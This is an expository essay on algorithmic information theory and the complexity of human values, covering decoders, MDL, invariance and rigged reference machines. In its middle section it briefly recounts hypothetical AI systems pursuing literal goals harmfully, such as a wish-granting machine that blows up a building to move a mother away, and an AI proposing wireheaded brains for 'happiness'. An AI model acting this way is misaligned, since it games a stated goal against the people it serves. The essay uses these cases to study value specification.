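# How Complex Are Human Values? Description Length and Its Dependence on the Decoder

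## Description length and the decoder

The complexity of human values is the amount of information it takes to specify what human beings care about. Philosophers and AI researchers argue over how large it is because the answer determines whether someone could write those values down as a few principles or whether any short list would leave out something that matters. Those who think the amount is large point to the variety of things people want, while those who think it is modest point to the human genome, which would fit on one or two CD-ROMs and gives rise to creatures with values. Both sides are counting bits, but a count of bits means little unless they also specify the decoder, which is the machine, organism or reader that turns the bits back into the thing they describe.

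The simplest way to measure information starts from a list of possibilities. A bit is one binary digit, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ cases, so picking one case out of N takes log₂ N bits. Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, gives the example of the 26 Latin letters, which fit in five bits each because 2⁵ is 32. But often there is no agreed list. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 paper, asked how much information *War and Peace* contains, and whether it makes sense to place the novel in a set of "possible novels". He had the same doubt about the hereditary information needed to reproduce a cockroach. He therefore proposed measuring the information in a single object by the length of the shortest instructions that rebuild it, which requires no list.

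The description length of a thing is the number of bits in a message from which a stated decoder can rebuild it. The decoder can be a computer, a cell, a brain or a person reading. It has to be part of the definition, because anyone free to choose a decoder after seeing the object can make the length as small as they like. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, notes that for every string of symbols there is a general-purpose decoder that rebuilds it from a message of zero bits, because the string is built into the decoder. Mathematicians therefore allow only decoders that a computer could imitate, so that not too much information can "be hidden in the decoder", and they agree in advance on one general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. Mahoney (2006) takes the same precaution for a long-running text compression contest. His *Rules for the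 Large Text Compression Benchmark* requires hardware and programming languages that are general purpose, open to the public and not specially designed to win.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x, relative to a reference machine U, is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x. Changing the reference machine can change K(x), but by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) sought a theory of prediction in which sequences with shorter programs have higher prior probability. There are several versions of K, but the differences between them grow only with the logarithm of the object's length and matter little for large objects.

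Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine is also given y, whose length is not counted. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) gives the example of sending a text to a friend who already has a similar one, so you need to send only the differences. The reduction can be large. Kolmogorov reported experiments at Moscow State University in which people guessed how literary texts would continue. The results put the information in the text at no more than 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character, compared with five or six bits for a letter encoded on its own. The lower figure does not count the knowledge of the language, style and subject that the guessers used.

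### The accounting rule

Suppose a decoder D rebuilds x from a message m, and suppose d is a program that makes the reference machine U behave like D. Then

K(x) ≤ |d| + |m| + c,

where the bars stand for length in bits and c is a small constant that depends on U but not on x or D.

The proof uses the trick behind self-extracting archives, which are compressed files that carry their own unpacking program. If your friend may not have the right software, Shen suggests, send the software and attach the compressed file to the end of it. Step by step:

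1. Write d in a language in which U can recognise where a program ends, and put m directly after it.
2. U reads d, finds that it is complete, and runs it with the rest of the input as data.
3. Running d on m produces whatever D produces from m, which is x.
4. So d followed by m is a program for x on U. K(x) is the length of the shortest such program, and it cannot be greater than the length of this one.

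The constant c covers the fixed instruction that makes U treat its input this way. Marking the end of d also takes bits, which |d| should include. The crude method in Gács's proof puts a marker bit after every bit of d, which doubles the length. Encoding the length of d in front of it adds far fewer bits, about 40 for a decoder of a million bits.

The rule is more useful turned around. It says that |d| is at least K(x) − |m| − c, so if x is complex and the message is short, the decoder must be long. Someone who produces a short message for a complex thing has found a decoder that already held most of it. (The rule gives only an upper limit on K(x), and sometimes a very loose one, since a decoder may hold plenty that has nothing to do with x. The brain that makes sense of the word "kindness" also knows the way to the bus stop.)

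The Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing a fixed extract of Wikipedia, applies this rule with money at stake. Contestants submit an archive and a program to unpack it, and the judges add the two sizes. For the 2017 winner, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page lists an archive of 15,242,496 bytes and a decompressor of 42,448, for a total of 15,284,944, so the decoder is about 0.3% of the total. A contestant could instead store the whole text inside the decompressor and submit an empty archive, but the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* FAQ points out that this gains nothing, because the decompressor is then as big as the text it replaces. The size of a large language model counts in the same way. GPT-sized networks predict text very well, but *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model that is one terabyte larger than its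 rival and saves a hundredth of a bit per byte makes up for its extra size only after about 800 terabytes of text.

### Ranking twenty fruits

To see where the bits go, suppose someone ranks 20 raw fruits from best to worst. The fruits are the ones Americans eat most often, as listed in the federal regulation in eCFR's *What are the 20 most frequently consumed raw fruits, vegetables, and fish* (2026). The sender and decoder both know the list of names, and every decoder in the example can sort.

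Twenty items can be ranked in 20! ways, about 2.4 quintillion, and log₂(20!) is about 61. A ranking with no pattern therefore takes about 61 bits to send, or 62 if only whole bits are allowed. No code can do much better for most rankings, because there are too few short messages. Fewer than 2⁵¹ messages are shorter than 51 bits, so under any decoder chosen in advance, fewer than one ranking in a thousand can have a message that short.

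Now suppose the person just likes sugar. The FDA's *Raw Fruits Poster (Text Version / Accessible Version)* lists 18 figures for each fruit, including sugar in whole grams (25 for a large apple). If the decoder already has that table, the sender only needs to name one of 18 columns, which takes five bits, and say whether to sort up or down, which takes one. Fruits that tie can stay in alphabetical order. This shortens the message from 62 bits to six.

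The six-bit message was short because the decoder already had the table. Without the table, the sender must supply the sugar column. That takes 100 bits, since each of the 20 numbers fits in five bits if none is above 31 grams, and the direction of sorting takes one more. At 101 bits, the "simple" description is much longer than the plain list. Only the order of the fruits matters, so the sender could leave out the grams, but sending an order of 20 fruits from scratch takes 62 bits, which is no shorter than the plain list.

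Real preferences are seldom this neat. Say the person ranks by sugar but loves grapefruit and hates bananas. The sender would naturally give the rule and then the exceptions. Minimum description length, a method statisticians use to choose between models, is based on this idea. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed picking the model that lets one write down the observed data in the fewest digits; Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, credits Wallace and Boulton with a similar proposal ten years earlier. The original form of the method is the two-part code, in which the sender describes a hypothesis H and then uses H to help describe the data D. The total length is L(H) + L(D|H), and the best hypothesis minimizes this sum.

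Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the principle with a table of heights and falling times. The sender gives the coefficients of Newton's law, the heights and, instead of the times themselves, the small differences between the measured and predicted times. A rule that is too simple leaves a long list of errors to send, and one complicated enough to fit every point takes more bits to state than it saves on errors.

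For the fruits, the sender has to say how many exceptions there are, which fruits they are, and where they go. The number of exceptions is between 0 and 20, which takes five bits. Identifying d items out of m takes log₂ of the number of possible choices, in bits, and *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the same formula for the second part of its code. Two fruits out of 20 can be chosen in 190 ways, which takes eight bits. Their new places can be chosen in 20 × 19 = 380 ways, which takes nine. The other 18 fruits fill the gaps in sugar order, so the exceptions add 22 bits in all.

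| The decoder already holds | The sender supplies | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| the names | the full order | 62 |
| the names and the FDA table | "sort by sugar" | 6 |
| the names and the FDA table | "sort by sugar", two exceptions | 28 |
| the names | the sugar column, "sort" | 101 |
| the names | the sugar column, "sort", two exceptions | 123 |

If the decoder already has the table, the rule saves bits even with many exceptions. With eight exceptions the message takes 61 bits, just under the 62 for a plain list, and with nine it takes 65. If the decoder lacks the table, the sender must also send the sugar column, which makes the message longer than a plain list for one person's ranking. But the rule saves bits for three people who all rank by sugar with two exceptions each, because the sender sends the column only once. Each ranking then takes 23 bits, and the total is 169, compared with 186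 for three plain lists. Whether a table is worth its bits therefore depends on how many descriptions use it.

Minimum description length is more practical than Kolmogorov complexity because it uses only codes for which a computer can always find the shortest description. As a result, it misses some regularities. Description lengths also still depend on the decoder. Grünwald concedes that L(H) for the same hypothesis can be very large under one code and quite short under another, which makes the choice of code for hypotheses a weak point of the two-part method. Roos describes later codes that do better, including one that minimises the worst-case excess code length over the best fit in a class of models, but someone still has to choose the class.

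### Running time, output size and discovery

Description length is easily confused with other things people call complexity, such as computing time. K(x) puts no limit on how long the program may run, so an object with a low K(x) may take too long to compute in practice. Kolmogorov saw this as an important disadvantage of his definition, because some objects have very short programs that can rebuild them only through computations of "a thoroughly unreal duration". Some related measures count running time as well as length.

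The size of an output also doesn't determine the length of its shortest description. Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The other comes from tossing a coin, and its shortest program almost certainly contains the whole sequence. Sometimes the larger object has the shorter description. A short program can print all 2.4 quintillion rankings of the 20 fruits, while a program that prints a single patternless ranking needs about 61 more bits to specify which one. Variety in what people want is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that its description must be long.

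The difficulty of finding a description is separate from its length. A thousand digits from the expansion of π look random to anyone who doesn't recognise them, yet a short program prints them, and it was just as short before anyone thought of it. There is no general method for finding such programs. Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every x. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, stop at the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits, and print it. The number one billion takes only 30 bits to write, so the searching program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that has no program that short. (If the K-computing program were itself longer than a billion bits, a larger number would do.) This is a contradiction, so no program computes K. Limiting the programs' running time does not make the problem go away. *Learning,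 Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys time-limited versions, in which the difficulty of recognising compressible data depends on unsolved questions about the foundations of cryptography.

As a result, upper limits on K(x) are much easier to establish than lower limits. Anyone can establish an upper limit by producing a description that works. But every sound formal theory has a ceiling above which it cannot prove a lower limit for any particular string. Shen puts this ceiling very roughly at 100,000 bits for the usual systems of arithmetic and set theory. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above that ceiling, but this cannot be proved in those systems. Writing out an adequate description of human values would show that their complexity is at most the length of that description plus the length of its decoder. The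 fact that no one has yet found a short description doesn't show that none exists, and a claim that the shortest runs to millions of bits would have to rest on something other than a formal proof.

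## What the claim that human values are complex asserts

The complexity-of-value thesis is the claim that what humans value has no short description that would produce good results if acted on. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, who developed it in blog essays from 2007 onwards. One of these, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", describes an imaginary machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The machine fulfils the request by making the gas main explode, which throws her body clear. The user could add that she must be alive, and then that she must be unhurt, but each added condition still leaves out something else the user cares about and didn't think to mention. "Get my mother out" is enough for a firefighter,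 whose brain supplies the rest, but the machine would need the rest to be specified.

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*, another of the early essays, explains how human values became complex. Natural selection has a single criterion, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves through its own offspring and its relatives'. An animal could in principle want only that and work out how to achieve it, but it would need a concept that biologists didn't have until the 20th century. Simple brains instead evolved rewards for more immediate things that tended to go with reproduction, such as sugar, fat, sex and allies. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get those rewards, and their descendants invented contraception, which allows sex without reproduction. An animal that wanted only to reproduce would value fat because it believed fat was useful before a hard winter.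 It would drop that belief once food was plentiful, whereas humans still like the taste. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire", though the thousand is a figure of speech.

Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2016, is the fullest statement of the thesis. Its main evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake. Frankena included life, consciousness and health; pleasure, happiness and contentment; truth, knowledge and wisdom; beauty and the experience of it; virtue; love, friendship and cooperation; justice in who gets what; harmony in one's own life; power and achievement; self-expression, freedom, peace and security; adventure and novelty; and reputation and esteem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* calls this list one of the most comprehensive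 anyone has suggested.

Some items might be good only as a means to others. Freedom, for example, might matter only because free people are happier. The entry's test is to imagine something very powerful that wants only happiness. If all it could do was give people a little more freedom, it might do that. With more power, it would find better ways to produce happiness and would end up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Anyone who thinks something is missing from this outcome values more than just happiness.

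Yudkowsky concludes that nobody could encode Frankena's list in a page of Python code. The text of the list would fit easily, since it is only about 600 characters long. On this view, a page couldn't hold whatever an English-speaking reader uses to tell friendship from flattery or justice from revenge, so nearly all of the claimed complexity is in this decoder.

### Three parts and a truth condition

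The entry breaks the thesis into three propositions. One of them, intrinsic complexity, is that value consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. The entry illustrates this with someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. The person explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. At each step, the person gives an answer that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

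Incompressibility means that attempts to reduce human values to one elegant principle fail, and also that no simple instruction will happen to lead to good outcomes. The second claim is much stronger than the first. Even if human values took a million bits to write down, pursuing some quite different goal that can be stated in a hundred bits might give people most of what they wanted. The shortest goal that works can't be longer than the shortest exact description of human values, and it could be far shorter.

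Fragility, the remaining proposition, means that a description with a small part missing may lose nearly all of the value.

Yudkowsky contrasts values with knowledge, which seems to have a simple core: prefer simpler hypotheses and those that fit the evidence. Evolution selected humans for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, yet they went on to work out the motions of the planets. The thesis says that ethics has no such core. If it had one, an AI trained to behave well in a varied set of cases might also behave well in very different ones.

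The entry also says that, for the thesis to be true, there must be no reliably knowable way, using workable and acceptable methods of building AI, to write an AI's goals as something algorithmically short and still get enough of the possible value. Elsewhere it says that the things we want AIs to want are complicated in the Kolmogorov sense, but the thesis could be true even if this claim were false, as the entry's own caveat shows. The caveat describes a hypothetical Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with about 100 states that simulates whole evolutionary histories, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one like humanity. The rules for a two-symbol machine of that size take about 1,700 bits to write down. If such a machine existed, the Kolmogorov complexity of human values would be low, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.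 The thesis would still hold, because the computation would be infeasible and because creating and destroying all those minds would be monstrous.

The thesis also exempts what Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions. In the comments on a copy of *Complexity of value*, an entry from the reference site Arbital, a reader asked what "meta" covered. The answer was anything that adds a level of indirection, such as an AI that asks about ambiguities or models what its users want. So the thesis is about goals that someone writes out in full, and a short instruction to find out what people value doesn't refute it.

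### The counting argument

Why expect a short description not to exist? The entry's main reason is that most strings don't have one, just as most rankings of 20 fruits don't. Fix any decoder and take strings of n bits. To shorten a string by k bits or more, the sender needs a message of at most n − k bits. The number of messages that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1,

and each of them decodes to at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings in all, so the fraction that can be shortened by k bits is less than 2¹⁻ᵏ. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives this proof and adds that it still works if the decoder has some fixed extra data to consult.

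The entry applies the argument to a description of 1,000 bytes and says that fewer than one in 1,024 such strings will compress to 990. That understates the case enormously. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the fraction is below 2⁻⁷⁹, or about one in 600 billion trillion. (Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the entry seems to have treated ten bytes as ten bits.)

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to a string picked at random, with every string equally likely, and people rarely describe anything like that. A page of a novel is also a string, and the guessing experiments at Moscow State University suggest that it can be described to a reader who knows the language in less than a third of its letter-by-letter length. Human values came from evolution, growth and upbringing, which could well leave patterns in them.

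The coding theorem in Bédard's notes shows how much a string's probability depends on the process that produces it. Someone who types 8,000 random bits has one chance in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ of typing all zeros. But if the random bits are run as a program, and some 100-bit program prints 8,000 zeros, the chance of getting that output is at least one in 2¹⁰⁰. In general, the probability that a random program prints a string x is between 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ and a fixed multiple of that, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A random program is therefore more likely to print a given simple string than a given complex one.

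A genome is a little like a program, with the organism as its output. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review, lists a strong bias towards simple traits among the common properties of the maps that biologists have studied from genes to traits. It cites *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022). For example, a symmetrical cluster of proteins takes less information to describe than an irregular one, so random mutations produce it more often. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer-drawn figures that "grow" from a few numerical genes. None of this work is about motives, and even for real developing bodies, the biomorph paper says that clear evidence will be harder to find.

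Each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the chance of any one string, but it also nearly doubles the number of strings that are that complex. Complex outputs therefore remain fairly likely as a group, and it doesn't follow that values are probably simple. The counting argument does mean that anyone who claims a long description of values can be compressed to a few bytes needs some reason to expect a pattern, but it doesn't determine how long the description is.

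### Why the evidence has to be indirect

A direct proof of high complexity would be better than an argument about typical strings, but any given theory can prove such results only up to a limit. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin established this in the 1970s by adapting the argument that no program computes K. In his version, the program searches through a theory's proofs instead of through all strings, and prints the first string y for which it finds a proof that K(y) is greater than N. Apart from N itself, the program contains little more than the rules of the theory. Once N is comfortably larger than the length of those rules, the same contradiction follows, because a program shorter than N has printed a string whose complexity is supposed to be greater than N.

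Every reference machine has a ceiling, but its height depends on the machine. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports an objection by the logician Panu Raatikainen to Chaitin's suggestion that the ceiling measures a theory's power. Raatikainen pointed out that for any theory one can choose a machine that brings the ceiling down to zero.

Someone who thinks human values are complex therefore has to argue from indirect evidence. Philosophers have repeatedly tried to reduce value to a single principle without persuading one another. This is some evidence of complexity, but most people would also fail to find the simple rule that generates the digits of π. Knowing how something was produced is more informative. People are confident that the results of a million coin tosses are complex because they know how coins behave. The equivalent for values would be an account of how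 genes, brains and cultures produce them. It would also have to be about the right thing, because "values" can mean at least four different things.

### Four things called values

Suppose a man buys a bar of chocolate at a railway station. His values might be:

- his observed choices, meaning this purchase and everything else he does;
- his innate drives, such as a liking for sugar that he never had to learn;
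- his felt preferences, meaning what he finds himself wanting, down to the brand and the cup of coffee with it;
- what he would endorse after reflection, which might be to eat less chocolate, or to stop worrying about it.

These needn't be equally complex. A full description of his choices would have to include his mistakes and what the kiosk had in stock. Nearly everyone shares his liking for sugar, and describing it requires no details about railway stations. *Thou Art Godshatter* is about drives and the feelings that grow out of them. But someone deciding what a powerful AI should aim at presumably cares most about what people would endorse after thinking it over, and the complexity of that depends on how thinking would change their values.

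Shen proves that applying a fixed computable procedure to a string can raise its complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of the procedure. There is no such limit on how far the complexity can fall, since a procedure can replace every string with a single zero. If reflection is anything like a computation on a person's feelings, it can add only what the procedure and any new experiences bring in. It can also throw away almost everything, so complex feelings could lead to simple conclusions.

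### Whether reflection would make values simpler

The computer engineer Wei Dai made this objection in 2011 on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's essays had appeared. If our actual values are the ones we would hold in reflective equilibrium, a state in which our principles and our judgments about cases no longer conflict, then the evolutionary story doesn't show that they are complex. On reflection, we might drop many of our messy motives as mere behaviour. Dai gave the example of boredom. Many people wish they got bored less easily, and it isn't obvious that they would want to write boredom into their goals. Dai saw the question as less about which values to discard than which to create, so each candidate needs a reason to be included. This matters in practice because, if the right answer is simple, someone might find it within a few decades and write it into an AI directly.

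Several people replied that they wouldn't give these things up. Most people would probably refuse to discard sympathy for other conscious beings, or the wish not to have an outside agent manage their lives too thoroughly, but this is a prediction, and Dai reported not being sure of keeping either. Another participant argued that reflection often sets priorities instead of deleting desires. For example, a novelist may disapprove of reading funny websites while a chapter is unfinished but not object once it is done.

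A more ambitious reply was that simplicity is rare, so the burden of proof falls on those who claim it. Only a few of the vast number of possible value systems are simple, and a human brain holds a great deal of data. Expecting all of it to reduce to a short summary would be like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. This is the counting argument again, with better physical support because the brain does contain so much detail. But much of that detail has nothing to do with values. Dai's example was the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette syndrome, which no one would count among their goals. Simple cases are also common in some large classes of things, including much of mathematics. The reply is incomplete without a reason to think that the relevant part of the brain's detail survives reflection, which was the point in dispute.

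The most concrete reply was that even utilitarianism, supposedly one of the simplest moral theories, leaves a lot to decide. A utilitarian must still decide whether running two copies of the same mind doubles its pleasure, whether a machine matters more if it stores a bigger number in its reward register, whether to maximise total or average happiness, and what to do in an infinite universe. Dai answered that this shows at most that all values are complex, not that human values are more complex than a pleasure-maximiser's. A further difficulty is that settling an open question need not take many bits. Ten such questions with eight possible answers each would take 30 bits in total. Stating the options precisely could take many bits, especially defining what counts as pleasure.

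Participants also doubted that reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions. Someone suspicious of simplification will guard against it, while someone attracted to simple theories will not, and both may end up satisfied. In that case, considered values could be simple for some people and complex for others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised a deeper worry about theories on which the truth about value just is whatever inquiry concludes. On such theories, it is unclear what inquirers are trying to find out. In his entry, Yudkowsky similarly concedes that the thesis can't be definitely established without first settling on a theory of what makes things valuable.

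One participant thought that learning that human values are simple wouldn't help if nobody knew what they were, because builders can only give an AI what they know, and their uncertainty would itself take a long description. A commenter on Arbital made a related argument, that what matters is whether people are ready to commit irrevocably to a particular specification, and they clearly aren't. The commenter held that they still wouldn't be ready even if everyone were certain that they wanted nothing except as much diamond as possible. The reply was that complexity matters for modest tasks too. If it is hard to tell an AI to paint all the cars pink without it also filling the galaxy with pink cars, then the problem arises even when nobody is deciding humanity's ultimate goals.

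### The best case for a simple theory

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick defended versions of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, hedonists often also count as good the lives and worlds that contain pleasure. A hedonist can agree that people want everything on Frankena's list, since all of it tends to bring pleasure, directly or later on. One simple aim can also lead to very different lives in different circumstances. The title of *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* refers to this sort of gap between simple values and complex outcomes.

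The hard case for hedonism is a universe full of maximally happy brains, which most people find appalling. The hedonist can use the evolutionary story to argue against the thesis. If people came to care about status and novelty because their ancestors who did so had more children, then the feeling that a world without them is missing something might be a leftover of that history and no guide to what is good. In a two-part code, hedonism would then be the short rule and the contrary intuitions would be errors in the data, like small discrepancies in a table of falling times, so a rule adjusted to fit all of them would be worse.

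This position is respectable, and the mathematics doesn't rule it out, but it has two weak points. First, evolution produced pleasure along with our other feelings, so the hedonist has to explain why pleasure is a guide to value when the others aren't. Hedonists usually answer that anyone in pain knows directly that pain is bad. Second, the position relies on an appeal to simplicity. A simpler theory of the planets is more likely to be true, other things being equal, but one participant in the 2011 discussion objected that the usual reasons for preferring simple hypotheses apply to facts, and it isn't clear that they apply to what one should want.

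A short English statement of hedonism doesn't show that hedonism has a short description. "Maximise pleasure" is 17 characters long, but readers understand it largely because they know pleasure from experience. A machine without that experience needs a definition. The tiny programs in Yudkowsky's example seem to meet the shortest definitions, such as a learning program receiving a high reward, and most hedonists would not accept a universe of those programs. Pleasure may turn out to be a natural kind, with a compact description that brain scientists will one day write down. If it is only a loose family of things that human brains do, its description could be long.

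In the 2011 exchange, a critic pointed out that utilitarians had gone 60 years without producing a theory precise enough to program. Dai replied that they had little reason to try until recently.

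## How far the choice of reference machine can change the answer

Suppose we measure the complexity of an object x on two reference machines, U and V. Let K(x) be its complexity on U and K′(x) its complexity on V. Since U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V, which is a program that makes U treat the rest of its input exactly as V would. Let a be the length of the shortest interpreter for V that runs on U, and b the length of the shortest interpreter for U that runs on V.

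An interpreter is a decoder, so the accounting rule applies. Put the interpreter for V first and the shortest V-program for x directly after it, and the two together are a program for x on U. Exchanging the machines gives the same result in the other direction:

K(x) ≤ K′(x) + a

K′(x) ≤ K(x) + b

These two inequalities make up the invariance theorem. The larger of a and b is the machine constant, and neither depends on x.

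As the LessWrong post *turing complete vs turing universal* explains, the proof requires that U can read a fixed string of bits and behave like V from then on. This is slightly more than being able to compute anything computable. Some systems can compute anything computable but need the whole V-program translated into a less compact code, which can multiply the program's length instead of adding a constant.

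### A machine rigged for human values

The theorem puts no limit on how large a and b can be. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, makes the point with a string of a million coin tosses, and the same trick works for human values. Let v be a full account of what humans value, and suppose for illustration that its shortest program on an ordinary machine U is a million bits long. Now define V as follows:

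- If the input is just 0, V prints v.
- If the input starts with 1, V drops the 1 and runs the rest as U would.
- Any other input produces nothing.

V is a universal machine, since it can run any U-program by adding one bit to it, and the complexity of human values on V is one bit.

V can imitate U after reading a single 1, so b is 1. The missing bits are in the interpreter for V on U. That interpreter followed by a 0 is a program that prints v on U, and every such program is at least a million bits long, so a is at least 999,999. Anyone who wanted to build V, or even write down its design for an ordinary engineer, would first need the full account of human values.

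Given random bits as input, V prints v more than half the time, while U does so with a chance of about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Yet nothing in the definition of universality rules V out, and Müller notes that in the mathematical theory "all the universal computers are created equal". V could be rigged to favour a thousand texts instead of one, with programs of about 11 bits each, but the counting argument holds for every machine, so none can have short programs for most texts.

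### How long interpreters are

Textbook proofs usually leave the machine constant unspecified. The computer scientist John Tromp designed a language for calculating it. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, gives very compact interpreters for the language and uses them to put figures on program lengths. The language has three ingredients: 00 defines a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s ending in 0 stands for a variable. According to Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus*, an interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits, the same space as 29 letters of ordinary text. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* presents several other tiny machines designed for the same purpose.

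Even smaller designs exist. The Talk.Origins Archive lists universal Turing machines by their numbers of states and symbols, including one with seven states and four symbols that Marvin Minsky found in 1962. Its rule table has 28 entries of about six bits each, or 168 bits in all. But such machines need their input in an elaborate code, so a short rule table doesn't guarantee short programs.

Interpreters that connect Tromp's language with more familiar ones are longer:

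| Interpreter for | Written in | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| binary lambda calculus | binary lambda calculus | 232 |
| Brainfuck | binary lambda calculus | 829 |
| binary lambda calculus | PC machine code | 3,064 |
| binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 |
| a Lisp with many features | binary lambda calculus | 163,654 |

Brainfuck is a deliberately minimal language with eight commands. The machine-code figure is for a 383-byte interpreter that justine (2022) suggests attaching to compressed files so that they unpack themselves. The C version won a prize in a contest for obfuscated programs, and IOCCC's *2012/tromp* (2012) gives its length as 650 bytes, or 952 with the layout. The C version compiles to just under six kilobytes, or about 48,000 bits. So the length of one small interpreter can range from 232 bits to tens of thousands, depending on the language it is written in and what that language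 already provides.

Standard interpreters for languages such as Python take up megabytes. Much of that is for speed and convenience, and a bare interpreter for the core language would be far smaller. But if the reference machine includes Python's libraries, the interpreter has to reproduce them too, and they count towards the constant.

The constant is a worst case, and actual differences can be much smaller. A program that lists the prime numbers takes 167 bits in Tromp's binary lambda calculus, and one he quotes in Haskell, a language used in industry, takes 23 bytes, or 184 bits. The constant for these two languages is far larger than the 17-bit difference, but a program that lists primes uses very little of what makes the languages different. Both directions of the theorem matter, but people often measure only one. Tromp, for example, leaves the reverse interpreter, for binary lambda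 calculus in Brainfuck, as an exercise.

For an object of millions of bits, the choice among ordinary programming languages matters little. If a description of human values took ten million bits in the Lisp dialect, moving to binary lambda calculus would lengthen it by less than 2%. This holds only for machines about as small as these two. A brain or a large trained model is also a decoder, and an interpreter for one could be longer than the description.

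For an object of a few hundred bits, the choice of reference machine can decide the answer. A patternless ranking of 20 fruits takes 62 bits, and even Tromp's smallest interpreter is almost four times as long. The Brainfuck program for printing "Hello World!" is 112 bytes long, while a program in Tromp's language can contain the text itself and needs only four extra bits. So if one person says that a moral theory takes 200 bits and another says 400, they may disagree only about the programming language.

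### The search for a natural machine

Most people feel that the rigged machine V is unnatural. If we could define "unnatural" mathematically, there might be one correct set of complexities and no constant to worry about. Müller tried to find such a definition, starting from the fact that V needs only one bit to imitate U, while U needs about a million to imitate V. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that are hard to imitate.

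To make this precise, Müller feeds a universal machine random bits one at a time. After each bit, the machine handles the remaining input as some machine would, possibly a different one, so it has in effect become that machine. (If one of the two possible bits would make it lose its universality, Müller gives it the other.) V becomes U as soon as it reads a 1, whereas U needs a long and very unlikely string to become V. If this random walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares could serve as weights. U would have a large weight and V a tiny one, and a weighted average over all machines would give each string a probability that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

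The walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the next and 1/8 at the one after, so the chance of never leaving is

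1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

More than a quarter of the walks that start at M₁ therefore never return, so the share of time a walk spends at any given machine falls to zero in the long run, which leaves no weights to use. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine in it mostly produces a slightly modified copy of itself.

Smaller collections of machines do have stable shares. In one example, every machine resets to a chosen universal machine whenever a certain string appears in the input. But someone has to choose the string and the machine, so the arbitrary choice remains.

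Müller also gives a more general reason to expect failure, which is that nothing fixes the names of the outputs. A new machine, W, can run every program just as the ordinary machine U does, except that it prints v wherever U would print a single 0, and prints 0 wherever U would print v. On W, human values are as simple as a single 0 is on U. Comparing how hard the machines are to imitate cannot show which one is rigged, because swapping the two outputs twice restores the original. The same interpreter that makes U behave like W also makes W behave like U, so a and b are equal.

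This is an extreme case of an ordinary problem. Someone who wants to measure the complexity of the state of a box of gas must first write the state as a string, and can list either positions or velocities first. Müller argues that any attempt to remove the constant must fail because of this freedom to rename things. The argument is not a theorem, but no one seems to have found a way round it.

Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some agreed machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that this only moves the choice to the agreed machine. In practice, people can still reject W on grounds outside the theory, because describing it in any language they already use takes about a million bits. A similar test is how easy a machine is to build, which depends on the laws of physics, and at least the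 person doing the measuring didn't choose those. Neither test picks out a single machine, but for long descriptions, excluding the grossly rigged ones is enough.

### Where a short interpreter isn't enough

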